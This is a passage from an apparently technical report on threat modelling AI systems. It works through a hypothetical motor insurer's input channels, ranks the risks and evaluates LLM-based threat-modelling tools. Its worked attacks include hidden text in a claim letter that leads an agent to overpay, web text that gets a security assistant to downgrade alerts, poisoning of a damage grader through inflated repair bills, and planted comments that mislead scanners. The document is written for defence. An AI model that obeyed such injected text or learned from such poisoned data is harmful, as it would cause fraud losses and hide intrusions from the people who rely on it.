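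NIST took comments on the December 2025 draft until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists no later draft and gives the status as "reviewing comments". The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it used to say "AI". So far only the wording seems to have changed, since the page defines "Generative SI" the way people usually define generative AI. NIST is also developing more specific sets of security controls for AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. These controls could fill some of the gaps in its taxonomy.

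### Describing attackers by what they can influence

Security testers usually describe an attacker by network position, login access and privileges. By these measures, a stranger who can only send email is among the weakest attackers. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that threat models should also record each attacker's influence capabilities. A member of the public may be able to submit prompts or upload files. A remote attacker can often choose text that ends up in logs, email headers and web pages. An insider may be able to edit a knowledge base or the labels on training data. A supplier may control a plugin or a dataset, and someone nearby can change what a camera or microphone picks up.

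Allahbakhsh and colleagues' main example is an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts. The attacker has no login and can't see the assistant's instructions or touch the model, but does control a website involved in the intrusion. The attacker puts text on the site telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. The assistant looks up the site while investigating and may then mark a serious alert as minor, so the intrusion can continue. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count this as a successful attack because the assistant failed at its job, but they wouldn't count a strange answer that had no such effect.

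Kiribuchi and colleagues already note what access each attack needs, such as large numbers of queries or the ability to add training data. But their table starts from the attack, whereas Allahbakhsh and colleagues start from a person and work out what that person can reach. Starting from a person seems better for malicious data, because it brings in people whom a team might not think of as having any access. The paper by Allahbakhsh and colleagues offers an argument and a worked example, but no experiment to show that testers who use this approach find more.

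A list of influence capabilities also needs estimates of how likely each attempt is to reach the AI system, and how many attempts an attacker would need. Someone who emails an AI assistant's owner can be fairly sure that the assistant will read the message. Someone who posts a comment on a web page has only a tiny chance of getting it into a pretraining dataset. Both can "influence an input channel", but the emailer needs one message, while the commenter may need hundreds of thousands of comments.

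An attack can also depend on feedback. Graham-Cumming's attack on his own spam filter worked only after he could see which messages had arrived. A useful catalogue entry would include how much data the attacker can place, how likely it is to reach the model, and whether the attacker can see the result.

Like ATLAS, the proposal leaves out failures that have no feasible attacker behind them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues class these as quality problems rather than security problems. This keeps security reports focused, but if the quality team doesn't check messages between agents either, nobody will notice when an agent writes to its own reviewer.

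### One shared catalogue, or each system's own design?

If everyone used a single catalogue, a supplier and a customer could be sure they meant the same attack, and researchers could add up incidents from different companies. Teams would also learn about attacks they would not think of themselves. For example, few engineers would guess from a data-flow diagram that training a model on lists of three-digit numbers can give it a preference for wolves.

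But a team can't learn from a catalogue how much an attack matters to its particular system. The hidden text on the attacker's website has the same entry whether the alert assistant can close alerts by itself or only suggests a ranking to an analyst who reads them all. In the first case the attack could hide an intrusion completely, while in the second it might waste a few minutes of the analyst's time. The difference depends on the assistant's permissions, which are found in the system's design and not in any list of attacks. A team that starts from a list may also consider only the attacks on it, and so miss those discovered after it was published.

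Giving each attack several labels, for its input channel, method, possible goals and the access it needs, would probably work better than a single hierarchy. A catalogue sorted by goal lists an attack three times if it serves three goals, as the NIST index does. Sorting by method avoids the repetition but puts very different results under one entry, as in the Japanese list. ATLAS already does some of this labelling, for maturity and type of system. Tables that match entries between catalogues, like those of Kiribuchi and colleagues, also help, although the matches are rarely one to one. Their single entry for prompt injection corresponds to six entries in the NIST taxonomy and four in ATLAS.

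For most teams, it makes sense to start from the system's own design and use the catalogues afterwards to check for omissions. A team with no security experience might do better to begin with one of OWASP's short lists, to learn what such attacks look like. The check is most informative when it turns up an attack with no route on the team's diagram. Either the system is safe from that attack or the diagram is missing an input channel, and the team needs to find out which.

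## How should the attacks on a particular system be listed and ranked?

The procedure below starts from the system's own design and has seven steps. Most of them come from published threat-modelling practice, but the combination, the ranking method and the worked example are this report's own. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on a real system.

1. Write down what the system must never do, in terms that a test could check.
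2. List every input channel, including those that only staff or suppliers can write to.
3. For each channel, record who can write to it, whether a model learns from the data or reads it, what the model can then do, whether the system stores the data, and whether the data can reach another AI.
4. Ask how each class of attack could use that channel.
5. Trace the most worrying attacks from entry to loss.
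6. Rank the channels and match each one to a control.
7. Revise the result when the system changes.

The first step, which comes from Allahbakhsh and colleagues, is to set goals that a test could show the system has failed to meet. They reject goals such as "the assistant should be trustworthy" because no test could show that failure. For their security assistant, a better goal is that it never closes a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation.

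For the second step, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) has a useful checklist of places where trust changes in an agent system, including where outside content enters the context, where saved memory enters a new session, where one agent writes to another, and where a developer installs something from a public registry. The distinction between learning and reading follows *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), which separates attacks on the model during development from attacks on its context and attacks on its actions.

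The questions about suppliers and permissions are there because existing methods can miss both. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* describes a trial of three methods on a real system that reads customers' emails and PDFs and writes market reports. All three found data poisoning and two found prompt injection, but none found threats from the supply chain or from giving the AI too much freedom to act. The trial covered only one system, so other teams might get different results.

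### An insurer with nine input channels

A hypothetical motor insurer handles 6,000 claims a month. Claimants upload a letter and photographs of the damage. An image classifier, called the grader, rates the damage from 1 to 5. An agent then reads the letter, looks up similar past claims, consults its memory and exchanges messages with agents run by 120 repairers. It can approve payments of up to $2,000 without human approval. Every three months the insurer retrains the grader on closed claims, using the final repair bill to work out what the grade should have been. All the figures about this insurer are invented.

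The insurer sets three rules. The agent must not pay more than the damage justifies, must not pay into a bank account that staff haven't verified, and must not give a claimant's details to anyone who doesn't need them for the repair.

| Input channel | Who can write to it | Learned from or read | What the model can then do | Stored? | Can it reach another AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage photographs | Claimants, or repairers for them | Read by the grader | Set the damage grade | In the claim file | Only as a grade |
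| Claim letters | Claimants | Read by the agent | Approve payments, message repairers | In the claim file | Yes, if the agent quotes them |
| Past claims | Earlier claimants and repairers | Read by the agent | Change payments on similar claims | For years | Yes, if the agent quotes them |
| Agent's memory | The agent, after reading anything | Read by the agent | Approve payments, skip checks | Until someone deletes it | Yes, if the agent quotes it |
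| Repairers' messages | Repairers, and anyone who can mislead their agents | Read by the agent | Approve payments, change bank details | In the claim file | Yes, in both directions |
| Closed claims for retraining | Claimants, repairers and claims staff | Learned from by the grader | Set grades on all later claims | In the grader's parameters | Only as a grade |
| Tool descriptions and replies | Software suppliers | Read by the agent | Misuse any tool it has | Descriptions are | Yes, if the agent quotes them |
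| Standing instructions | The insurer's developers | Read by the agent in every session | Anything its permissions allow | Yes | Yes, if the agent quotes them |
| Supplier's language model | The supplier, and anyone who poisoned its data | Learned from before purchase | Anything its permissions allow | In the model's parameters | Yes, through what the agent writes |

One claim file can supply data to several of these channels. Its letter arrives as a new claim in March, the agent retrieves it as a past claim in June, and the photographs in the closed file train the grader in July. Each use allows a different attack and needs a different control.

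The "who can write" column should name the person who originally wrote the data, not the account that saved it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats web pages, uploads and emails as hostile but counts a company's own retrieval stores as part of the trusted core. Strangers wrote most of the text in the insurer's archive, although it looks like such a store because only the insurer's staff and software can edit it.

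Assumptions about trust within the system need the same care. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides a healthcare assistant into eight zones and assumes that data moving within a zone is safe. An insurer making the same assumption would miss the memory channel, the highest-ranked of the nine channels, if it drew one zone around the agent and its memory.

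### Asking what each attack could do

A claimant could attempt evasion by exaggerating the damage in the photographs with editing software or by uploading a picture of another car. If the website shows the grade immediately, the claimant can keep editing the photograph until the grade rises, or collect enough grades to copy the grader. Thousands of large images could exhaust the computing budget. The photographs can also poison the grader later, when the claims close. Prompt injection through the photographs fails because the grader can output only a number from 1 to 5 and the agent never sees the pictures.

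OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* has similar questions for narrowing a long list of threats. According to the guide, if a company's only worry about its agent is a data leak, and the agent has no way to send data out, the company needn't treat the risk of indirect injection. This saves work, but the entry is worth keeping, along with the reason for dismissing it, because a later change could make that reason false.

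It also matters whether people have a motive to fool the model. The same guide points out that a patient who photographs a rash for diagnosis usually has no such motive, but might have one if a restaurant owed them compensation for the rash. The insurer's claimants always have a motive, since each of them gains from a higher grade.

### A claim letter that pays out the same day

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) proposes examining an agent one model call at a time, recording everything in the context along with the attacker's aim and method. For an attack through a claim letter, the call to examine is the one in which the agent decides on the payment.

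1. A claimant with $400 of damage uploads a letter containing hidden text, which says that an assessor has already agreed a much higher figure.
2. The agent reads the letter together with the grade, its standing instructions and a few similar claims.
3. It accepts the hidden text and approves $1,950, just under the limit at which a person would look.
4. The money goes out that day. The insurer has lost $1,550 and has no particular reason to reopen the file.

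Suppose a fraud ring holds 40 policies, makes one claim on each, and writes its letters by hand, and that 0.5% of such letters work. Its expected gain is

40 × 0.005 × $1,550 = $310

If 20 rings try this in a year, the insurer loses about $6,200.

### A repair bill that pays out three months later

A dishonest repairer could use the retraining instead.

1. The repairer photographs customers' cars in front of its own sign. The damage is light, but it bills for serious damage.
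2. The claims close at the inflated price. In the training data, light damage next to that sign now counts as grade 4.
3. Over three months the repairer contributes 180 of the 18,000 closed claims, or 1%.
4. The insurer retrains the grader, which learns to associate the sign with grade 4.
5. The agent now approves about $800 too much on each of the repairer's 60 claims a month.
6. Those claims close as well, and the next retraining strengthens the association.

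The loss per quarter is

60 × $800 × 3 = $144,000

The repairer was overcharging from the start, but the bills matched the grades only after retraining. Before that, someone was likely to ask why they differed.

The counts measured on language models don't carry over to an image classifier, so the insurer would have to test its own grader to find out whether 180 examples would be enough.

Examining model calls one at a time would miss this attack, because when the agent approves the payment, its context contains a grade from the company's own model and nothing suspicious. An attack tree works better because it starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards to everything that must be true first. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree, poisoning requires that the attacker can reach the training data or pipeline, that the owner retrains the model, and that the data gets little checking. They rate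 the likelihood of tampering with the model at only 2 or 3 out of 5, because they expect the attacker to need a break-in or an insider's privileges. The repairer needs neither, because sending bills is its normal business.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline, gives a similar example, in which an employer screens job applicants with a model and updates it after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. The applicants' résumés and the interviewers' decisions would then shape the next version of the model, as repair bills shape the insurer's.

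### Ranking the channels

The ranking uses six criteria:

- Exposure is high if the public can write to the channel and the data almost always reaches a model, and low if only staff or suppliers can write to it.
- Attempts counts how often an attacker can try, including practice elsewhere.
- Harm is the cost of one success until somebody notices it: low is under $5,000 and high is over $50,000.
- Persistence is low if the effect ends with one claim, and high if it could last for months.
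- Spread records whether the data could enter another AI's context.
- Evidence is strong if criminals have profited from similar attacks, medium if the support comes mainly from experiments or demonstrations, and weak if the team is arguing by analogy.

The first two overlap with factors that the OWASP AI Exchange lists for judging likelihood, such as the attacker's access, tools and budget. Persistence and spread have their own columns because a false memory or a copied instruction can keep causing losses after the attacker has stopped.

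Harm is easier to estimate if we assume that the agent will do whatever the data asks. For example, a false memory that one repairer's bills need no checking could cost the insurer $48,000 a month, and nobody outside the company would have a reason to complain. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, recommended treating a language model as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have.

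| Input channel | Exposure | Attempts | Harm | Persistence | Spread | Evidence | Rank | Rank with an automated attack writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory | Medium | Medium | High | High | Yes | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Repairers' messages | Medium | High | High | Medium | Yes | Medium | 2 | 2 |
| Closed claims for retraining | Medium | Low | High | High | No | Weak | 3 | 5 |
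| Past claims | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Yes | Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Damage photographs | High | High | Low | Low | No | Strong | 5 | 6 |
| Claim letters | High | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | Medium | 6 | 3 |
| Tool descriptions and replies | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Yes | Medium | 7 | 7 |
| Standing instructions | Low | Low | High | High | Yes | Medium | 8= | 8= |
| Supplier's language model | Low | Low | High | High | Yes | Medium | 8= | 8= |

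A channel must rank above another if it is at least as bad on each of the first five criteria and worse on at least one. For example, the agent's memory must rank above past claims. This rule limits how arbitrary the order can be, but it settles only 6 of the 36 pairs in the first ranking, and the rest depend on judgement. The team should write down its reason for each close call so that someone can challenge it.

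Rough estimates in dollars can help with those close calls. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a year that some repairer poisons the grader, and that the insurer takes six months to notice. The expected loss is

0.1 × $288,000 = $28,800

This is well above the $6,200 for hand-written letters, so closed claims rank higher. The calculation is worth doing only where the order affects what the team does next, and doing it for every channel would mean inventing most of the numbers.

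The strength of the evidence for an attack doesn't affect its rank, because the insurer's damage grader could be vulnerable to poisoning even if nobody has poisoned one yet. Weak evidence is a reason to run a test before buying an expensive control. Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise reporting how many trials the testers ran and how many succeeded, because a model may respond differently each time.

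### Giving the attacker an automated attack writer

Now suppose the fraud rings can use software that writes and improves injections. A ring can rehearse thousands of times on its own copy of a similar agent and then submit only 40 polished letters. The insurer sees no more attempts than before. If 20% of the letters now work, each ring expects to gain

40 × 0.2 × $1,550 = $12,400

With 20 rings a year, the insurer's loss rises from $6,200 to $248,000, and claim letters move from sixth place to third. The ranking rule alone would put them above photographs, because both channels now get a high number of attempts and differ only in that a letter can spread.

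The rating for number of attempts also rises to high for past claims, the agent's memory, and tool descriptions and replies, because an attacker can rehearse that text in the same way. Memory stays first in the ranking, partly because an attacker can use a letter to reach it.

Poisoning the grader drops from third place to fifth when the attacker has an automated writer. It is no less dangerous than before, but that tool helps most with attacks whose main difficulty was finding the right words. Software can't make the insurer retrain more than four times a year, and each poisoned example still needs a car, a customer and a bill.

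This change in the ranking is an inference from the invented figures. A team could replace the 20% with its own result by hiring testers to use such a tool against a copy of its agent.

### Why one multiplied score can mislead

Many teams rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Nagaraja and Bahsi do this for their healthcare assistant. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, and an unauthorised medical procedure scores 3 × 4 = 12. They also list the attack paths behind each score. Managers can easily sort risks by these scores.

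Before the rings had an automated writer, the insurer might have scored its two worked attacks like this:

| | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim letter | 4 | 2 | 8 | $6,200 |
| Poisoned grader | 2 | 4 | 8 | $28,800 |

The scores are equal, but one loss is almost five times the other. This can happen because the ratings only show order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two ratings has no fixed meaning. Multiplying a probability by a sum of money avoids this problem, though the result is only as accurate as the estimates.

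The score also understates large changes. The automated writer raises the number of successful letters from four a year to 160, so the expected loss grows 40-fold. The likelihood rating rises only from 4 to its maximum of 5, which raises the score from 8 to 10.

A single score also doesn't show which defences would help. Payment limits help against the letters but much less against the grader, where each overpayment is modest and looks correct. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a heat map, a grid of likelihood against impact, which at least keeps the two separate. A company that has to report one score could attach the full row from the ranking table.

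### Matching each channel to a control

In the next table, "prevents" means that ordinary software or a fixed procedure blocks the main attack on that channel, however persuasive the data is. "Limits" means that the attack can still work but should do less damage or be detected sooner.

| Input channel | Control | Effect | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory | Memory accepts only fixed fields, such as a repairer's opening hours | Prevents | Wrong opening hours |
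| Repairers' messages | Repairers fill in a fixed form, and staff confirm new bank details by phone | Prevents | Inflated prices on a valid form |
| Closed claims for retraining | Staff regrade a sample and compare repairers before each retraining | Limits | Poison spread thinly over many repairers |
| Past claims | The agent receives dates, grades and amounts but no free text | Prevents | Past payments that were themselves inflated |
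| Damage photographs | Staff inspect a random sample of cars before payment | Limits | Most exaggerated claims |
| Claim letters | Software calculates the payment from the grade and the policy | Prevents | A misleading summary for staff |
| Tool descriptions and replies | Software blocks a tool if its approved description changes | Prevents | False replies, or a description that was malicious from the start |
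| Standing instructions | The agent can't edit them, and two developers approve each change | Prevents | A careless or dishonest approval |
| Supplier's language model | The team tests each version and keeps the previous one | Limits | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tests |

The table doesn't include a filter for hidden instructions, although the insurer should probably use one as an extra layer. Brauchler and *SoK* both treat checks that depend on a model as helpful but not sufficient. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends other general measures, including limiting access and volume and making output less detailed. For example, the insurer could hide the grade from claimants, which would make it harder to tune photographs.

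Some obvious controls prove weak when the team puts numbers on them. For example, the insurer handles about 200 claims a day, so a daily limit on total payments has to be high enough for honest claimants. The limit would stop a sudden flood of fraud, but 160 false payments spread over a year are fewer than one every two days and would never trigger it.

How the insurer analyses the results of a check can matter as much as the check itself. If staff regrade 1,200 closed claims chosen at random, about 12 will come from the dishonest repairer. Even if all 12 grades are wrong, they raise the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which is easy to dismiss. The errors are obvious when staff sort the results by repairer.

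Published guidance supports several of these controls. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. It also says that operators should be able to restore a known good state, which for the insurer means keeping an older grader and its training data. NIST's draft outline assigns security controls to stages of a model's life, such as training, deployment and maintenance. It covers predictive AI, so it would help with the grader but not the agent. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the versions for agents were still only planned in October 2026.

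The controls also have drawbacks. Without free text, the agent can't learn from an old letter that a certain car's bumper hides an expensive sensor. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests starting with the biggest risks and the cheapest controls, and naming who is responsible for each. The developers surveyed in *Emerging Challenges* similarly asked for templates, clear ownership and a link to the ticket system they already used. Only seven people answered, and they had read about the methods without using them, but their request is easy to meet by turning each row into a ticket assigned to one person.

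### When to revise the threat model

ETSI requires companies to revisit their threat modelling when they add or change a setting at any stage of a system's life. It also says that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. For the insurer, that means a review after any of these:

- a new tool, data source or connected agent
- a new model, or a new version of an existing one
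- a change in permissions, including a higher payment limit
- a change in what the system stores or trains on
- an incident, or news of a cheaper or stronger attack

Some of these changes don't show on a data-flow diagram. If the insurer raises the agent's limit from $2,000 to $5,000, the diagram stays the same, but a successful attack by letter could now cost about $4,600 instead of $1,550.

Changing the model can make possible an attack that the team had ruled out. Suppose the insurer replaces its grader with a general model that handles both pictures and text. The system still takes photographs and returns a grade, but the new model can read words on a piece of paper lying on the car's bonnet, so a photograph can now carry an instruction. ETSI warns about unused capabilities like this, giving the example of a model that accepts several types of input in a system that uses only one.

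A new connection adds a row and may change existing ones. If a car-hire firm's agent joins the system, the team has to list what the agent can send, then check every channel whose text could reach the agent.

The insurer won't see every change. A repairer might connect its agent to a public mailbox, and strangers could influence the messages the agent sends to the insurer. Contracts can require repairers to report such changes, but some will forget. The review therefore also needs a fixed schedule. The quarterly retraining is a convenient time for it, because ETSI already requires companies to repeat their data checks when they revise a model through continuous learning.

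## Can an AI draw up the threat model?

Skilled people need a long time to write a threat model like the insurer's, and more time every quarter to revise it. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 100 cloud systems that took experts over 2,500 hours to build, or about 25 hours each, including both designing the systems and listing the threats to them. A language model can list threats much faster. Its list is often a useful first draft, but the evidence so far doesn't justify treating it as complete, especially for attacks on AI components.

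### How the tools work

Most of these tools take a description, a diagram or code and split it into components and data flows. They then look up known threats that might apply, and a language model writes an entry for each one, usually with a reason and often with a mitigation.

*PriMod4AI*, the privacy tool from February 2026, looks threats up in two collections. One is LINDDUN, an established list of seven kinds of privacy threat, such as linking separate records about the same person. The other covers attacks on trained models, such as membership inference, and comes from about 30 publications. For each data flow, the tool starts with a short record of the source, the destination and how sensitive the data is. Software retrieves the seven most relevant passages from the collections and puts them in the model's context with the record. For one flow of facial data, the model listed the threats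 that unencrypted data might leak in transit and that an attacker might reconstruct faces from stored templates. Each entry names the collection it came from, which makes it easier to check. The tool doesn't yet suggest mitigations.

STRIDE GPT, an open-source general security tool, can also read a whole code repository. A planning model divides the code into subsystems, an agent explores each one, and a final step looks for threats that span several subsystems. The agent can consult reference cards on OWASP's lists for language-model applications and agents, and on the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues. STRIDE GPT also suggests mitigations, draws attack trees and writes test cases.

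Other tools differ mainly in what they read and what guidance they give the model. *ASTRIDE* (2025) uses models trained to interpret diagrams of agent systems, while *Auspex* (2025) puts detailed advice on threat-modelling practice into its prompts. *ThreatForest* (2026) turns repositories into attack trees. It produces an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application, and a reviewer would need eight hours to go through the steps at two minutes each.

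### How much the tools find

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues ran the most relevant test for AI systems in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). They gave two tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications whose developers had deliberately included security flaws, 70 in total. One tool was their own, proposed in an earlier paper, *ThreMoLIA* (2025), because existing tools were not adapted to language-model threats. It ran on GPT-5 and, in some runs on one application, also received project documentation. The other was Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram without a language model.

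The new tool's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, against 39 for Microsoft's. Without the extra documentation, the new tool covered 53. One of the applications was a bank with an AI customer-support assistant, which had ten of the flaws. At its best, the new tool covered all ten, while Microsoft's covered none, so a tool that does reasonably well on ordinary software can miss the AI part entirely. But all ten flaws concern one kind of assistant, so the test doesn't show how the new tool would handle something like the insurer's damage grader.

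The table compares this test with two others that published figures. "Share found" is the best result in each.

| Test | Systems | Reference answer | Share found | False entries counted? | Attacks on AI in the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamov and colleagues | 2 applications | 70 planted flaws | 93% of flaws | No | Yes, 10 flaws |
| Munshi and colleagues | 100 cloud systems | Threat models by security engineers | 98.7% of STRIDE categories, 49.9% of ATT&CK techniques | No | No AI catalogue used |
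| *PriMod4AI* | 2 AI systems | Another AI tool's output, filtered by an analyst | 85.2% of privacy categories | Only as differences from the other tool | No |

A high score can mean very little when the categories are broad. STRIDE has only six categories, so a model that lists all six for every system will score 100%. In the tests by Munshi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did much worse at naming specific ATT&CK techniques, which is closer to what an engineer needs. About 12% of their systems were AI or computing platforms, but the reference threats came from general security catalogues, so a model could score 100% without listing training data poisoning as a threat.

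The *PriMod4AI* figures have a similar problem. On the face recognition system, one version of the tool named 82.1% of all possible privacy categories and matched 85.0% of those in the reference. Naming the same number of categories at random would have matched about 82%. Across both systems and both language models tested, the tool beat random guessing by only 3 to 9 percentage points. It may name so many categories partly because its prompt tells the model to expect at least one privacy threat wherever the data is sensitive.

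Other tests are less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) compared 56 threat models that six tools produced for two biometric login systems with threat lists written by novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had found. The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability.

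Models also seem to be better at describing a threat than at matching it to a catalogue. *ThreatForest* scored 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1 for its threats, attack trees and mitigations on seven cloud applications, but only 0.29 for linking attack steps to ATT&CK techniques. A panel of language models gave these scores, and experts checked them. Software that compares the meanings of texts did the linking, and a better component could replace it. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best language model reached 72% accuracy at labelling known threats to 5G networks with STRIDE categories. A wrong label matters if the team uses it to choose a control.

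The biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how many entries are false or duplicates. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid, since there is no upper limit on the number of valid threats, and they use a language model to remove invented ones. Their argument is a fair reason not to count every extra entry as an error. But a tool that listed its whole catalogue for every component would score very well on their measure, and the team would have to read all of it.

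### What a good score can hide

Comparing a tool's threat model with one by experts can't reveal a threat that the experts missed, and may even count against a tool that finds one. In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, Zelenskiy and Sadovykh (2025) tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the reference list, and a simple scoring program would have marked these as false. The models' work still lacked the depth and reliability of the experts' own.

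Planted flaws avoid some of this problem because everyone knows they exist, but they include only what somebody thought to plant. Running the tool again helps less than one might hope. On the bank application, Adamov and colleagues gave their tool some project documentation and it missed 9 of the 63 flaws. With more documentation it missed 11, including six that it had found before. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the number of flaws missed both times would be about

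63 × (9/63) × (11/63) ≈ 1.6

The actual number was five. The sample is small, but it suggests that some flaws are hard for the tool however often it runs. For the same reason, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *PriMod4AI* treats agreement between its two language models as a sign of reliability, but both models read the same retrieved passages and could make the same mistake. They also disagreed about attacks on models, with one finding 11 kinds in the driving system and the other seven.

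A tool that depends on a catalogue also inherits its gaps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. It lists several that ATLAS didn't then cover, including ways of copying commercial language models through their public interfaces. ATLAS has grown since, but any fixed collection goes out of date. The language model may fill some gaps from its training, and *PriMod4AI* tells it to use its own expertise as well as the retrieved text. Nobody has measured how often this works for attacks missing from the catalogue.

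Catalogues can also miss whole kinds of problem. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* found that the one method with its own software tool covered four AI-aided processes most broadly, but that the methods tested did little to find threats from exposed standing instructions or unsafe use of a model's output. A tool built on ATLAS would also inherit its assumption that every attack comes from an adversary.

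Tools that examine one data flow at a time may miss attacks that run through several. When the dishonest repairer poisons the insurer's grader, for example, each flow looks routine by itself.

### The tool can be attacked too

A threat-modelling tool is itself an AI-enabled system, and much of what it reads comes from people the team has no reason to trust. An open-source contributor could use indirect prompt injection in code comments, or a supplier in its product documentation, to make the tool leave out a threat.

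A false statement might work better than an instruction. Suppose the insurer's software supplier falsely writes that its tool descriptions can't change after approval. A threat-modelling tool that relies on this claim could reasonably leave rug pulls off its list. If the tool also reads the company's earlier threat models, as *ThreMoLIA* does, the omission could carry over into the next one.

A search of research preprints found no demonstration of such an attack on a threat-modelling tool, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest evidence comes from AI tools that review code, and it is mixed. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports that misleading comments added to 100 code samples, such as claims that a security team had approved the code, had little effect on eight models. *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (Mitchell, 2026)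 reports that comments could mislead models in Cloudflare's study of seven. Threat modelling may be more exposed, because a code reviewer can compare a comment with the code next to it, while a threat model also depends on facts that aren't in the code, such as who can write to a server.

Attackers have already tried to influence AI security tools. Koi Security found a malicious software package that included a claim that it was safe, apparently written for AI scanners to read. The package had 18,988 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). There is no evidence that the claim fooled any scanner, and Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of the claim.

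An attacker might be able to make an AI tool overlook part of a system without persuading the model of anything. STRIDE GPT's release notes describe a bug in how the tool chose which files to show its planning model. It took them in alphabetical order, so one large folder near the start could use up all the space. On a test application with six services, the tool left two out of its plan and still reported that the analysis was complete. This was an accident, but anyone who could add files to a repository might have caused it on purpose. The latest version samples files from every folder and records any subsystem it skips.

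The same release stopped the agent from reading a hidden folder where some automated build systems store an access token. Before that, an attacker could have planted an instruction in the code telling the agent to copy the token into its report. It is safer to run such a tool on a copy of the code that contains no credentials, in an environment that can connect only to the model.

### Dividing the work

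Software is well suited to the repetitive parts of threat modelling, but people are still needed where the answer depends on facts that aren't in the documents, or where a mistake would leave no trace.

| Task | What software can do | What people should check |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Draft a diagram from the code | Whether it matches a separate list of services, suppliers and data sources |
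| List the threats | Propose entries and quote the evidence for each | Threats it dismissed, and attacks that no catalogue lists |
| Rank them | Do the arithmetic and apply fixed ranking rules | The estimates of loss, and which risks to accept |
| Choose controls | Suggest options and draft tests | Whether the control works on the real system |
| Keep the model current | Run again after each change and show what differs | Why an entry has disappeared |

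Software can also check some of the AI's work. STRIDE GPT now compares every piece of code that the model quotes with the actual file before recording the threat. This catches invented evidence, but not threats that the model left out.

A team can make omissions visible by requiring an answer for every combination of input channel and class of attack. The insurer has nine channels, so seven classes of attack (poisoning, evasion, exhaustion, copying, hidden instructions, poisoned memory and spread between agents) require 63 answers. Each answer must describe a threat or give a reason for ruling it out. Software can confirm that none is blank. A person can then start with the reasons for ruling threats out and check any that depend on a supplier's word.

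*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, suggests criteria for judging the descriptions of the threats that remain. A description should fit the particular system, explain why the threat matters, identify the design flaw and propose a mitigation. The reviewer needs enough experience to apply these criteria. Shostack + Friends says that a threat model a chatbot wrote for a magazine article is bad, relies on dated information and is "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert".

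A team worried about hostile text could run the tool twice, once on everything and once without code comments or supplier documents. Some differences between the results won't be signs of an attack, because comments contain real information and language models vary from run to run. But if the tool reports a threat only when a supplier's document is left out, someone should check whether the document's claims are true.
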